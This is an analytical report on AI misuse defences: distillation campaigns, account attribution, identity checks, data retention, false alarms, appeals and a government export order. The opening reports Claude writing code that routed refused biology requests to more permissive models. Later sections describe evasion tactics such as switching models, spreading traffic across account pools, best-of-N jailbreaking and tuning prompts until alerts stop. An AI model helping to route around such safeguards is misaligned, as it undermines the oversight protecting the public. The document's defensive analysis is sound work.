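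The operator also changed the platform so that more permissive models received the biology requests Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator presented the change as a way to deal with excessive refusals. The research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

The ban therefore did little more than interrupt the scientists for a few days. The classifier did better, since it had blocked every exchange connected with the original application, but it could not stop the scientists from using another company's model. The risk depends on how much they lost by switching to that model, which we cannot learn from either measure.

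Similarly, Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, first tried to extract cyber capabilities from Claude Fable, but switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model when Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 is also Anthropic's, so if a provider protects only its newest model, attackers may switch to an older one.

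A ban can reduce harm even when some of the banned users move to another model. Suppose 60% of the people a provider bans move to a model that is half as useful to them, and the rest give up. The harm they do falls by 70%. If they all move and the other model is just as good, the harm doesn't fall at all. One company's defences therefore reduce harm most when its model is well ahead of the alternatives for the task.

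Some of those alternatives are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Someone who runs one on their own computers has no account that a provider could monitor, cap or ban, so neither concentrated oversight nor a uniform limit can reach them.

Distillation makes this gap more serious because the copies lack the original model's safeguards. Anthropic argues that if the copies are released openly, their capabilities will spread beyond any single government's control. A provider that fails to link a few thousand accounts could therefore help create a model with no accounts to monitor. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, but the argument about safeguards doesn't depend on that interest.

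### Attributing accounts before banning them

Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to a particular organization before it acts, instead of banning them one at a time. Splitting traffic across accounts hides an actor from reviewers who look at each account separately, but it gives reviewers who can link accounts more chances to find the actor. Suppose an actor has 300 accounts and reviewers have a 1% chance of catching each one in a given week. If they ban only the accounts they catch, the actor loses about three a week and replaces them. If one caught account leads them to all the others, the chance that the network survives the week is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, compared with 99% for a single account.

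The calculation assumes that catching any one account exposes all the others, and that each account's chance of being caught is independent of the others'. Alibaba divided its accounts into at least two pools. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

To trace the accounts in the February campaigns, Anthropic compared their internet addresses, the technical data attached to their requests, and the infrastructure they used. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Some of Moonshot's requests carried data that matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Linking accounts this way requires a provider to keep usage records, which reduces users' privacy.

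Anthropic learned useful things from attribution. It discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and then saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude release. But publicly naming Moonshot and DeepSeek did not stop them. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, about seven times the February figure, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days, about 80 times the February figure. Better detection may explain part of these increases.

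Attribution can also go wrong when actors share accounts. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions to specific companies, but that confidence is easier to justify for a whole campaign than for each request in it.

The largest reported success came from changes that did not require Anthropic to identify users. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that the data distillers obtained fell by around 90 to 99%. The Chinese-language news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu, 2026) describes the main measures. Distillers most want the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, so Anthropic restricted access to it and added classifiers that block attempts to extract it. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. Accounts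 that keep trying to extract the reasoning get tighter usage limits, and Anthropic charges them for blocked requests.

Most of these measures resemble restricting a capability for everyone and concentrating oversight only on users who persist. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, but the published figures do not separate the effect of the bans from the effect of the other measures.

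Cutting distillers' data by 90% may not cut what they learn by 90%. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had shrunk by 90%, 15 million would have remained, almost as many as in all the February campaigns combined. The type of data matters too. In Anthropic's tests, summaries of Claude's reasoning were clearly worse for training than the full reasoning, but still valuable. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

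### Identity checks and shared warnings

Identity checks make each account harder to replace. Anthropic asks for one when it sees signs of abuse. Most customers therefore avoid the check, but so does a malicious user whose accounts show no such signs.

The effect of identity checks depends on how long accounts last. Alibaba used over 3,500 accounts at its peak. If each new account needed a verified identity that cost $50 on the black market, replacing them all would cost about $175,000, which a company of its size could easily afford. Xu reports that Anthropic banned some accounts within two hours of their first attack. If every account lasted only two hours, Alibaba would have needed about 42,000 new ones a day, at a daily cost of about $2.1 million. The $50 price is an assumption, but the calculation illustrates why identity checks and fast detection work much better together than either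 does alone.

Identity checks can also fail. A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic investigated got accounts past the checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and took over other accounts whose owners had verified their real identities. The virologists' platform evidently found new identities without much difficulty.

Sharing information helps AI companies detect actors who split their requests among several providers, which no company can do alone through attribution or identity checks. Suppose three providers each investigate any actor who sends them more than 500 suspicious requests a week. An actor who sends 300 to each would avoid investigation, but the providers would find all 900 if they compared records.

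In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, advised model developers, cloud companies and resellers to correlate what they see. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that the campaigns were deliberately spread over several providers and platforms. It also recommends looking for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for use that is out of proportion to a subscription. Both signs are based on volume, but they compare an account's use with what would be expected of its owner rather than with the busiest customers overall.

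Sharing has already helped with attribution. Other companies that saw the same actors on their own platforms corroborated some of Anthropic's February findings. It is less clear that sharing has reduced total distillation, because the distillers kept finding another provider. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* described distillers moving towards OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI strengthened its protections on 20 November. According to *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI said the success rate of attempts to extract protected reasoning had fallen from 54% to 0.2%.

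Six days later, Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reported that Moonshot had begun using Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic were blocking it. By December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* was describing the same shift among many Chinese companies. Faisal writes that Google has been banning suspicious accounts and that the gains from distilling Gemini have so far been limited.

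The warnings were not enough to get Google's defences ready before the traffic arrived. Still, each time a company has tightened its defences, the distillers have had fewer weakly protected models left to try, and this seems to be having some effect. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that Chinese developers were in serious difficulty as American companies and the US government tightened access. New US restrictions on their use of advanced chips came in the same month, so better control of accounts cannot explain all of the difficulty.

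## What identifying users costs in privacy and access

Anthropic needed records of what thousands of accounts had done to link them to one company. Many businesses had bought access to its models on the understanding that it would keep no such records. After Anthropic began keeping them anyway in June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each designed a system that leaves the records with the customer.

Closer oversight also affects people who have done nothing wrong. When harmful accounts are rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly harmless ones, and some of those accounts' owners cannot prove their identity.

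### Why providers want to keep conversations

A provider can check each request as it arrives and then delete it, but this would miss signs of misuse that only appear across conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A network administrator might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for an attack.

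Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who sends 500 has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A check that keeps no record of earlier requests can't link the 500 prompts, almost all of which fail.

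A provider could detect that attack without keeping any text, by counting how often its classifier blocks requests from each account. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for customers with zero data retention. But a count of blocked requests would not help against the attacker in Houze's example, whose questions might never be blocked. To connect those questions, a system has to store something about their content.

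A provider also needs usage history to spot stolen keys, and AI agents can carry an attack across many sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Anthropic already had a tool, Clio, for finding patterns without staff reading conversations. Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, has Claude summarize each conversation and leave out private details. It then groups similar summaries, describes each group, and drops groups that contain too few people. Analysts read the remaining descriptions. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

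Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. It is less suited to finding rare misuse because it drops small groups, which protects individuals but would also hide a single grant application about poxviruses. Clio also needs stored conversations, and Anthropic left out customers with zero data retention.

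### Thirty days of records for the strongest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 be kept for 30 days, even for businesses with zero data retention. It later extended the rule to versions 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Businesses could keep zero retention for older models by using them in a separate workspace. Nothing changed for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

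By default, none of Anthropic's staff could read the new records. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could look at it. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the records after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them.

Many businesses still objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets a new vendor hold sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. Rules also limit who may see some information, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, so a reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to read it even to confirm that a flag was a mistake. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* also mentions the GDPR,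 the European Union's data protection law.

Stored conversations can also become evidence. In May 2025, an American court hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention.

Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report, quoted by Axios, it said that keeping records posed real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but that it needed them to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI, its main competitor, did not adopt a similar rule.

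### Leaving the records with the customer

On 19 August OpenAI announced a system called Private Safety Processing. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that some risks show up only across several interactions. But under OpenAI's system, either the customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them in encrypted form and the customer controls the keys. OpenAI's software searches the conversations for patterns. If it finds one, OpenAI's staff learn the type of activity and how serious it seems, and the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account.

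Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, less than two weeks later. It developed the system with more than 100 customers, so it probably started well before OpenAI's announcement. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or work on cyber or biological weapons. Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at the US bank Wells Fargo, said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that banks had helped to shape the arrangement because they needed it.

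| | Anthropic's June rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores conversations | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google Cloud | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, if it chooses to |
| Who holds the keys | The company storing the data, or eligible customers who ask to | The customer | The customer, if it chooses to |
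| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations | The type and severity of an alert | No conversations |
| Who reviews a flag | Approved staff at Anthropic, or AWS on Bedrock | The customer, though OpenAI may act on the alert | The customer |

Anthropic says its own staff do not need to review the flags, but this does not settle whether the company receives a short signal like OpenAI's. Customers who use Claude through Bedrock or Google Cloud get the safeguards from the cloud company instead, and their data stay in that company's systems.

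Both systems were in use by December. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reports that Anthropic began introducing its system on 23 November and that customers must keep the records for 30 days. Two days later Pogorelec described it as a public beta, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come. In the meantime Anthropic had let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention. By late November OpenAI listed Private Safety Processing in its developer documentation and cited an appendix to the technical paper it had promised for September, so the paper has been published.

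Anthropic said its system gives customers the same privacy as zero data retention. Anthropic's staff indeed cannot read the conversations. But unlike zero data retention, the system requires a copy of them to be kept for 30 days. A hacker could steal that copy from the customer, or a court could demand it.

Customers also have to trust the software that reads their conversations. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses technical ways to reduce how much trust they need. One is remote attestation, which lets a customer check what software is running on a distant machine. Tetali lists software updates among the open problems. Each update replaces the program the customer checked, and a provider has to update its detectors often because attackers change their methods.

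### When the customer is the abuser

If a thief steals a bank's API key, the bank is better placed than Anthropic to review the resulting flag, because its staff want to stop the thief and know which of their programs should be running at night. They can also deal with an employee who misuses the model. According to Anthropic, businesses have long monitored their own staff and now want help monitoring AI agents.

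Customer-run review works badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. A company set up to commit fraud would have no reason to report itself, and it would learn from the alerts that its misuse had been noticed. It could then change its prompts until the alerts stopped. The operator of the virologists' platform would have had the same opportunity if it had reviewed its own flags.

Many customers have mixed incentives to investigate misuse. The maker of a writing app may dislike spammers but also earn money from them, so it may investigate slowly. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that zero data retention has moved the burden of investigation rather than removed it. A large bank has a security team to take on that burden, but a start-up may not.

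Providers keep some protection against dishonest customers. They decide which organizations are eligible, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying does not guarantee access. OpenAI can act on an alert even if the customer ignores it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models, which lets its staff read what the classifiers flag.

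OpenAI tells the customer in writing before it does this. An honest customer needs that notice to protect confidential work, but a dishonest one can use it to move elsewhere or delete records. The measure may therefore be more useful for preventing further misuse than for investigating past misuse.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Whoever reviews the flags, most of them may be wrong. Imagine a service with 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

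| | Accounts | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 99% | 990 |
| Harmless | 9,999,000 | 0.1% | 9,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | | 10,989 |

Only 990 of the 10,989 flagged accounts, or 9%, are harmful. That is about 900 times the rate among all accounts, which is 1 in 10,000, but about ten out of eleven flagged accounts are still harmless.

The detector already finds nearly all of the harmful accounts, so catching more of them would barely change the share of flags that are right. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless accounts instead of 0.1%, about half of the flags would be right. For nine in ten to be right, it could flag only about one harmless account in 90,000.

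The error rate also has to be measured per account, while many classifiers assess individual requests. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, a user who sends 10 harmless requests has a 1% chance of being flagged at least once, and one who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance. A provider that counts flags will therefore tend to suspect its heaviest users even if they are no more dangerous than anyone else, so it should also consider the share of each account's requests that it flags.

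Human review can remove most of these mistakes. If reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, 891 harmful and 500 harmless accounts remain flagged, so 64% of the confirmed flags are right. At ten minutes each, the 10,989 reviews would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. But reviewers would intrude on the privacy of nearly 10,000 harmless users by reading their conversations. In designs that leave records with the customer, the customer's staff would do most of this reading.

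Appeals correct some of the remaining errors, but only for users who appeal. If half of the 500 harmless users who were banned appeal and four in five of those appeals succeed, the provider restores 200 accounts and leaves 300 people banned by mistake. A company whose conversations OpenAI cannot read may also have to choose between appealing and keeping its privacy, because the evidence that would clear it could be a client's confidential file.

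Appeals are a poor guide to how many users are banned by mistake. Anthropic's published figures show that in the first half of 2026, users appealed about 3.5% of bans, and 10.6% of those appeals succeeded. If the only wrongful bans were those overturned on appeal, there were 42,000. If the bans that users didn't appeal were wrong just as often as those they did, there were about 1.2 million. The true number is probably in between, since people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

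Mistakes do less harm when the first response to a flag is mild. In the example, the detector flags about ten harmless users for every harmful one, so acting on every flag is worthwhile only if it prevents more than ten times as much harm per harmful account as it causes each harmless user. If a ban costs a harmless user $500 in lost work, banning everyone flagged has to prevent over $5,000 of harm per harmful account. With human review before any ban, that figure falls to about $280. An identity check that takes $5 worth of a user's time has to prevent only about $50 of harm per harmful account, even without review.

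A provider could therefore start by slowing an account down or asking for identification, and ban it only after a human reviewer has found evidence of harm. This would work poorly against someone who needs only one dangerous answer, because they could do the harm before the provider banned them. On subjects where one answer could be enough, it makes more sense to block the answer first and investigate the user afterwards.

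### People who cannot pass an identity check

An identity check takes most people a few minutes, but it can prevent others from using the system at all. Anthropic's check requires a government photo ID, and the World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identification. Many of them are children, and many of the adults are too poor to be likely customers, but refugees and homeless people may also lack documents. Other people have ID that no longer matches their name or appearance, for example after a gender transition.

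Some people have identity documents but also have good reasons not to show them. A journalist or dissident may worry that a government could obtain the provider's records. The documents are also valuable to thieves. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, said an attack on one of its contractors might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had handled appeals from people Discord had judged too young.

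The number of people a check excludes depends mostly on how many have to take it. If 2% of harmless users cannot or will not complete a check, checking all 10 million accounts in the example would exclude about 200,000 of them, while checking only the flagged accounts would exclude about 200. This is one of the better arguments for concentrated oversight, although those 200 people would lose access because of a false alarm they could not have prevented.

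Providers can reduce the harm to people without identity documents by accepting other evidence, such as an employer or university vouching for them. They could also let people who fail the check keep using weaker models. Trusted access schemes exclude people only from the capabilities a provider considers dangerous, so someone without documents can still get help with a job application.

The new privacy protections are also unequal. Axios reported that OpenAI designed its system for eligible business and API customers, and that its zero-retention controls do not cover people on Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans. A person who asks ChatGPT about an illness may therefore have less protection than a bank that uses the same model to summarize meetings. Customers who store their own records also need a cloud account and must pay for the storage.

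### Telling users and telling the police

A user whom a provider flags by mistake needs to know what happened, what they can do about it and how long that will take. It also helps if someone other than the original decision-maker hears the appeal. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, and losing an account they need for work might sometimes qualify.

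Naming the exact prompt behind a ban would help an attacker as much as an innocent user, so providers have a reason to be vague. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the user which rule and general type of activity led to the ban, and to give the full evidence to an independent reviewer if the user appeals.

The consequences are much greater if a provider goes to the police. OpenAI says the law requires frontier model providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. When its systems flag an image, OpenAI keeps it for manual review, even if the customer has zero data retention.

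Providers mostly decide for themselves whether to report users to the police. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might refer a case to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer self-harm cases at the time, out of concern for users' privacy.

That threshold drew criticism in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June. It had considered telling the police but decided the conversations did not show a credible or imminent plan. After the shooting, it loosened its criteria for referrals.

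A lower threshold for reporting users to the police may catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it also produces more reports about people who write violent fiction or say things in anger. If the provider in the example reported every account it flagged, ten in eleven reports would be about harmless people. Wrongly sending armed police to a user is far more serious than wrongly imposing a temporary ban, so the decision to report should be based on a human reviewer's reading of the conversation rather than a classifier's score.

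OpenAI's staff cannot make that judgement when they see only the type and severity of an alert. Customers who use Private Safety Processing will usually have to decide for themselves whether to call the police. A hospital or school might know the person and judge the threat better than OpenAI could, but a small app company may have nobody trained to judge it.

### An order about foreigners that cut off everyone

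On 12 June 2026, three days after its retention rule took effect, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The US government had ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

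The government feared that attackers could bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Nationality was also a poor indicator of who posed a danger, since an American criminal could bypass the safeguards in the same way and most foreign customers had no interest in doing so.

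The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, and even to Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because an address shows roughly where a connection comes from but not the user's citizenship. A photo ID may not prove citizenship either, because non-citizens can hold American driving licences.

Business customers made sorting users even harder. One API key might serve a company's programmers in several countries, or a sales tool that sends text to Claude without its users knowing. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their staff and programs could reach the models, even indirectly. Anthropic would have needed the same information from every customer before it could safely keep the models available to anyone.

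Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and by 1 July it had restored global access to Fable 5. The order had singled out some users by nationality, but American students and programmers also lost access to Fable for nearly three weeks.

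If Anthropic had recorded its users' nationalities in advance, it could have kept serving Americans. But it would have had to collect that information from millions of people who posed no risk, and foreign customers would have lost access anyway. Anthropic instead agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and said it would work with other companies to develop a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. These steps may help the government and Anthropic agree on how to fix a faulty safeguard before anyone orders a shutdown, but they would not help Anthropic carry out another order based on nationality.
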